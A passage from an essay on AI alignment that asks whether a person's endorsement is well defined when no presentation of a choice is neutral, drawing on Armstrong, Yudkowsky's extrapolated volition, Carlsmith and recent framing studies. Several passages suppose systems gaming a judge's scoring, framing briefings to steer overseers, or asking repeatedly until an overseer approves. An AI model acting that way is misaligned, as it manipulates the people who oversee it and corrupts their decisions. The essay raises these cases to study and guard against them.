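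In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models one dilemma in two wordings. Everyone must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B survive only if enough others do the same. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second. Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent, but only the first states outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. The second states that everyone will survive if more than half choose B, and leaves the reader to work out that A is safe. The models may have responded to what each wording made obvious, as people do when a combined presentation reveals the better bet.

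An AI judge that gave the same verdict under every wording might still not give the person's verdict. If developers trained it on ratings collected under one wording, it could consistently reproduce that wording's effect on the raters. If they then trained another system to earn the judge's approval, that system could learn which presentations the judge scores too highly, as it could with a human judge.

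Model judges may be more useful for finding frame-dependence than for resolving it. Developers could present the same briefing in many accurate ways, see which questions the judges answer differently, and show the overseer the versions that led to different verdicts. Some of those disagreements would be quirks of the model, and the model would miss some frames that affect only people. But the overseer would at least learn that the system could have presented the case differently, which they would have no reason to suspect from a single persuasive summary.

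## Can endorsement be well defined if no presentation is neutral?

An overseer who reads both summaries of the hospital plans may learn that one would lead them to close the hospital and the other to keep it open. They may still want to know which plan they really endorse, but if neither summary is neutral, that question may have no answer. Writers on AI have argued for two decades about how often this would happen and how a system built to do what people want should respond.

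### Filling the gaps in a person's values

In the 1948 survey, support for admitting communist reporters doubled when pollsters first asked about American reporters in Russia. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, suspects that most people were weakly attached to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question brought one of these attachments to mind. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he compares asking for their real values to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup, in which Diego Maradona scored against England with his hand. A commenter correctly replied that Argentina did win, and linked to the record. This reply makes the comparison more useful. Once football's official procedure has produced a winner, there is no further fact about who really won, but no official procedure exists for determining a person's values.

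Armstrong is most worried about underdefined values, he said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He thinks contradictory, changeable and manipulable values are relatively easy to deal with by comparison. For example, a country might elect a leader who starts to behave like a dictator. Many voters believe that people should resist tyranny and also that they should accept election results they dislike. This case has features of both tyranny and an unwelcome election result, and voters who have never considered one like it don't yet have a preference about it.

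An AI system that serves someone's values has to learn them from something, such as what the person says after new experiences. If their values depend on which experiences they have, a powerful system could arrange experiences that produce values it can easily satisfy. But if the system ignores everything that could have gone differently, it has too little information to act on. Armstrong concludes that someone has to choose how to fill the gaps, that several safe methods would fill them differently, and that the process is therefore "not value-free". For example, when he considers whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values, he responds by asking whether you want it to.

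Some methods are still better than others. Almost anyone would reject a method that treated each drunken wish as final. But someone choosing among the remaining methods can't claim to have simply discovered what the person wanted. Armstrong's proposal includes default rules for combining preferences so that the process always reaches an answer, but people's views about how to combine them can override most of these defaults. He doesn't want to rely only on making preferences consistent, because someone who cared about nothing would be perfectly consistent. If very different people all ended up with the same values, he would suspect that the process had discarded much of what they cared about.

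### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a very capable AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where people's extrapolated wishes converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes the definition, which refers to what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky hoped that people's values would converge, but accepted that there might be nothing humanity wants in this sense.

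Four years later, *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applied a similar idea to individuals. It identified what is right with the output of an enormous computation that people carry in their heads and cannot write down. The computation includes their present values and the arguments that would change those values if they heard them. It is fixed, so if a pill made Yudkowsky want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because by "right" he means the output of the computation he has now. This seems to rule out manipulation, but the computation is supposed to respond to arguments, and an argument that someone hears at the wrong moment might change their values much as the pill would.

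Marcello, a commenter on the post, saw no reason to expect the extrapolation to give one answer even for a single person, and warned of "nasty butterfly effects". The order in which someone heard the arguments, and their mood at the time, "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". People sometimes resolve a moral dilemma when one feeling overpowers another, and which feeling is stronger might depend on whether they have just had a cup of coffee. Marcello asked what an AI should do if reflection has more than one "basin of attraction", meaning a set of starting points that all lead to the same conclusions. There might also be no basins, in which case reflection would never settle.

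Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why we should expect human morality to be one of the few possible computations that give the same final answer whatever the order of their inputs. Dai also imagined a hostile superintelligence that finds an argument that would persuade someone to adopt a certain morality and then stop listening to other arguments.

Dai's first point is weaker than it looks. Few possible computations do arithmetic correctly either, yet people have learned to do it, so rarity among all computations is weak evidence about human minds. The experiments on order effects are better evidence, and they support Marcello. However, they cover minutes or weeks of thought, and nobody has watched a person consider all the arguments. One commenter in the thread suggested that the reflections people can imagine are too short to be a good guide to how long ones behave. Stopping early, as Christiano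 did by allowing Hugh only a few hours, leaves less time for small differences to grow, but order can change a verdict within minutes.

### Acting only on agreement, or drawing lots

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that one ought to build an AI "to act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't". Dai answered that anyone who doesn't expect much coherence should at least plan for an AI that halts without producing output. Another commenter asked whether a "singleton", a single agent powerful enough to control what happens in the world, can really choose not to act, since if it could stop an epidemic and does nothing, it has in effect decided to let people die.

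The hospital example has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the system recommends neither plan, the hospital stays as it is, and the overseer might reject that outcome whichever summary they read. Their verdicts would then differ only on which plan to adopt. A rule of acting on agreement therefore has to treat inaction as one of the options. If the rule defaults to inaction whenever the verdicts disagree, it can produce the only outcome that the overseer would reject after reading any of the summaries.

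Dai had a second objection, which applies even if all the arguments lead to the same conclusion. Nobody designed human minds to hear every possible moral argument, so the conclusions they converge on might be accidental and might horrify us now. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would let an AI go ahead if people converged on voluntary extinction. A verdict can be the same under every presentation and still be a bad one.

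More than a decade later, a commenter called orthonormal gave Marcello a different reply. One way to extrapolate humanity's wishes would be to simulate a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, let them live together comfortably and discuss what the AI should do, and have the AI carry out any plan that a large majority supports. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different futures, but orthonormal would still consider it a pretty good outcome if the AI honestly carried out a version chosen genuinely at random. An extrapolation can have many answers that are all far better than a universe full of paperclips.

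This reply gives up a single verdict but keeps much of what made one attractive. It depends, though, on the quality of the procedures in the draw, which someone has to choose, and many people would object to a thousand copies of one man. Orthonormal also had no answer for the case in which most procedures keep delegating the decision and never produce a plan. Another commenter suggested weighting each basin by the share of starting points and orders that lead to it, but those shares depend on how one counts arguments and orders, as in the attempt to average over orders.

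### Letting the overseer choose the presentation

A more natural idea is to ask the people concerned which procedure they want. Yudkowsky's definition includes this idea, since the AI is meant to extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". An overseer could likewise choose how to hear about the hospital plans. But, like Nina choosing between the film and the tables, they would already have heard something that may influence their choice.

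Suppose one presentation, f1, opens with the lives that closing the hospital would save and leads the overseer to approve plan X. Another, f2, opens with the longer journeys to emergency care and leads them to approve plan Y. After reading either one, the overseer says which presentation should guide the decision. There are three kinds of result.

| Case | Overseer's choice after f1 | Overseer's choice after f2 | Result |
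|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | f1 | f1 | f1, and so plan X |
| Two stable answers | f1 | f2 | Plan X or plan Y, depending on which they read first |
| Cycle | f2 | f1 | No stable choice |

If the overseer chooses f1 whichever presentation they start with, the regress stops. (The overseer might instead choose f2 from either start, which leads to plan Y.) That agreement is a good reason to use f1, unless the overseer chose it because it was easier to read or more flattering. A system that knows the overseer will choose between presentations can also write one that makes people want to keep using it, so the overseer's reasons matter as well as their choice.

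An overseer could reach two stable answers about how a briefing on hospitals should start. Reading about the lives saved might convince them that it should start with lives, while reading about the journeys might convince them that it should start with what residents stand to lose. Asking which presentation should govern the choice between presentations won't help if they always side with the one they have just read. The same problem can arise with Armstrong's question about drunkenness. He expects people to decide while sober whether their drunken values count, but they might decide differently while drunk. A commenter on his post mentioned a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered each major decision both drunk and sober, and carried out only those they approved in both states. Herodotus tells this story about the Persians instead. The rule treats both states equally, but it doesn't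 resolve any disagreement between them.

A cycle could arise if the overseer distrusts whatever has just influenced them. They read f1, worry that they were swayed by the talk of saving lives, and ask for f2, which they find alarmist, so they ask for f1 again. The decision then depends on when they run out of time. They might break the cycle by asking for a third presentation that combines both summaries. If they would choose the combined version after reading f1, f2 or the combined version itself, they have reached agreement. But the combined version has to put one summary first, so there are two combined versions, and the overseer's choice between those can again lead to agreement, two stable answers or a cycle.

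Agreement by chance becomes less likely as the number of presentations grows. Suppose there are n presentations and, after each one, the overseer picks one of the n at random as the best guide. The probability that every starting point eventually leads to the same stable choice is 1/n, which is a half for two presentations and a tenth for ten. Overseers don't choose at random, and a strong reason to prefer one presentation would produce agreement far more often. Still, Yudkowsky's clause can't guarantee that people's wishes about the method will identify a single method.

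### Deciding instead of discovering

These difficulties led Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher sympathetic to idealisation, to expect less from it. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith had treated this view as his best guess about the nature of value, but its circularity, its indeterminacy and what he calls its "passivity" bothered him. The indeterminacy is the problem Marcello described. The circularity also arises in the overseer's choice between f1 and f2, where a person needs some values to choose the procedure that is supposed to reveal their values.

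Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view can't provide a privileged standard of value. Even so, people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to the results of different kinds of reflection. But they can't spend their whole lives trying to approximate the person they would become under ideal conditions, and at some point they have to decide who to be.

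A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* had reacted more bluntly, writing that if a computer proved that hearing all the arguments would make them devote their life to cleaning outhouses, then "so much the worse for the version of me that's heard all the arguments". As a general policy this goes too far, because it would also let a patient ignore what a better-informed version of themselves would say about a drug's effect on the liver. Carlsmith's position avoids this problem, because the patient already values being healthy and is mistaken about how to stay healthy.

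Carlsmith's advice suits someone like Nina, who can decide to become a nurse and make that decision part of who she is. It is less helpful for Arthur, the system in Christiano's proposal that predicts Hugh's approval. If Hugh forms a preference only by deciding, Arthur can predict what he would decide after each possible briefing, but there is no existing preference for it to find. Arthur would have to leave the decision to Hugh, and the briefing would still influence him.

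### Whether there is a right answer anyway

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The despair of normative realism bot*, another of Carlsmith's essays, describes a strong version of this view, in which moral facts exist "over and above" the facts of the natural world. Other realists think that what is good for a creature is a natural fact, much like what is healthy for it, and that people can discover it by ordinary inquiry. If either kind of realist is right about the hospital, there can be a correct choice between the plans, in which case an overseer who chooses differently under f1 and f2 is wrong at least once.

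Realism implies that there is a definite right answer, but not that there is a definite fact about what a person endorses. The overseer's verdict would be evidence about the right answer, but it would still change with the summary. To know which verdict to trust, we would need an independent way to check the answer. That is especially difficult if moral facts lie outside the natural world, because it is then unclear how they could make people more accurate after reading one summary than another.

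Realists can reply that people may not have learned to reason well about morality yet. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Dai contrasts moral reasoning with mathematics, where someone who has checked a proof in a consistent system needn't worry that somebody else will prove the opposite. People who think about fairness have no such assurance, and for all we know they are on a "random walk" from one conclusion to another. A commenter answered that the Pythagoreans of ancient Greece reasoned carelessly about numbers, argued over whether irrational numbers exist, and may well have reached different solutions in different moods. Later mathematicians made the concepts precise, and the earlier confusion had not made arithmetic itself indeterminate. Dai replied that careful moral reasoning might be possible, but nobody knows how to do it yet, and it might turn out to be impossible.

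As the Pythagorean comparison illustrates, people's answers can depend on the order of the arguments even if one answer is correct, so order effects alone don't show that no answer is correct. The comparison may fit the question of whether slavery is wrong. But it is harder to believe that there is a correct choice between nursing and accountancy for Nina that doesn't depend on what she wants, and most of what people ask an AI system to do is more like Nina's choice.

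### Governing how preferences form

If systems can't avoid influencing what people want, one can try to regulate the influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that systems which structure people's interactions are "never neutral". They model a person's preferences and beliefs as changing over time in response to what an AI system does and also to how it presents information and asks questions. The system should try to improve the person's life, subject to five constraints:

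- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The system shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast.
- It shouldn't increase their factual errors.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

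If the second constraint stood alone, a system could easily satisfy it by changing the person until they liked the result, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those they would have had under a baseline, and caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time.

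Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the overseer cares about having a hospital nearby. Without the system, the figure would stay at 0.50 for three months. With it, the figure rises to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62. The gaps of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 add up to 0.24, so the system exceeds a total limit of 0.20. If the baseline is instead a human adviser, under whom the figure would have been 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58, the gaps shrink to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. They add up to 0.09, so the same system passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline and the limits reflect normative commitments, and note that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

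They reject a simpler rule, from work by Carroll and colleagues, which allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, but often little else would, which is also the weakness of Yudkowsky's reply to Marcello.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to treating all preferences alike. Calling some conditions of choice "ancillary" takes a value judgment, and they argue that even deciding what to ask someone requires a theory of value. One could ask a person about infinitely many comparisons, and to find out whether they value integrity, one has to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness is a good thing to ask about.

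Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what counts as a value and record how values support one another. They hope these models will distinguish values from fads and addictions, and changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. This would help with compulsive scrolling, which few people would defend as something they value. It would help less with the hospital case, because people recognise both saving lives and keeping emergency care close as worth caring about, and which of them the overseer would put first on reflection depends on the summary.

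### Questions with an answer and questions without one

Even if no presentation is neutral, endorsement may still be well defined for some questions. A question is settled for a person if every acceptable presentation would lead them to the same verdict, and open if some would lead to different ones. Endorsement is undefined everywhere only if every question is open, which is a much stronger claim than the experiments support. Most of the Princeton students gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, though for some of them that answer depended on which version came first.

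Armstrong expects people to shift little on what they see as their core values and most on issues they have thought about least. He adds that a value someone holds by accident can become part of their identity when others attack it. A firm answer today may therefore have an accidental origin, but its firmness matters more than its origin for an overseer's present decisions.

A single decision can contain both settled and open questions. If the overseer rejects leaving the hospital as it is whichever summary they read, but chooses plan X after some summaries and plan Y after others, it is settled that the system should recommend X or Y, but not which one. As with P*, the result depends on which presentations count as acceptable, so a system that labels a question settled should be able to specify the range of presentations for which that holds.

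### What a system could do with an open question

It could keep the options open, as Kanwal and Tran recommend when a system is unsure what someone wants. They include the person's ability to form new beliefs and preferences among the things to protect. Armstrong similarly advises against moving quickly into situations so strange that people's moral categories stop working, because he thinks a very bad result is more likely there than a very good one. But if plan X would save 30 lives a year compared with doing nothing, each month of delay means two or three more deaths. Delay also favours people who are content with things as they are. And a system can't keep every option open, since money spent on keeping the old building usable isn't available for hiring specialists.

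It is easier for the system to report that the overseer's approval depends on the framing. It would tell the overseer that they would probably approve plan X after one accurate briefing and plan Y after another, and show them both briefings. This respects the overseer and makes hidden steering harder. It doesn't guarantee a decision, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved after seeing them. The report also has its own order and tone, and an overseer who receives fifty such reports a day will stop reading them. One commenter on Armstrong's post preferred an AI that would frame the world in ways people approve of and hide what would upset them. Armstrong replied that deciding how to do this amounts to choosing among people's values. That AI would make these choices without telling anyone.

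The system could also ask again on another day, in another order or with another briefing, which can reveal whether the first verdict was a passing reaction. But it could also abuse this by asking until the overseer says yes. If the overseer has an independent 30 percent chance of approving a plan each time, a system that may ask up to five times and stop at the first yes gets approval 83 percent of the time. If it has to ask exactly five times and follow the majority, it gets approval 16 percent of the time. Someone therefore has to fix the number of questions in advance. Even then, when an overseer is evenly divided, the majority of a few answers depends mostly on chance.

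If the decision can't wait and the overseer remains divided, a fair tie-break is better than letting the system pick. The system could draw lots between plans X and Y, provided that it doesn't control the draw and that the overseer has rejected all other options under every acceptable presentation. The overseer may well endorse this method even without a settled view about the plans, though some people will find it intolerable to close a hospital by lottery. Someone also has to choose the odds. If two of three acceptable briefings lead to plan X, drawing a briefing gives X a two-thirds chance, while drawing a plan gives it a one-half chance. A system that uses lots should use one draw for the whole plan, because separate draws for connected decisions can produce a combination that nobody would approve under any briefing, such as closing the hospital and hiring more specialists to work in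 it.
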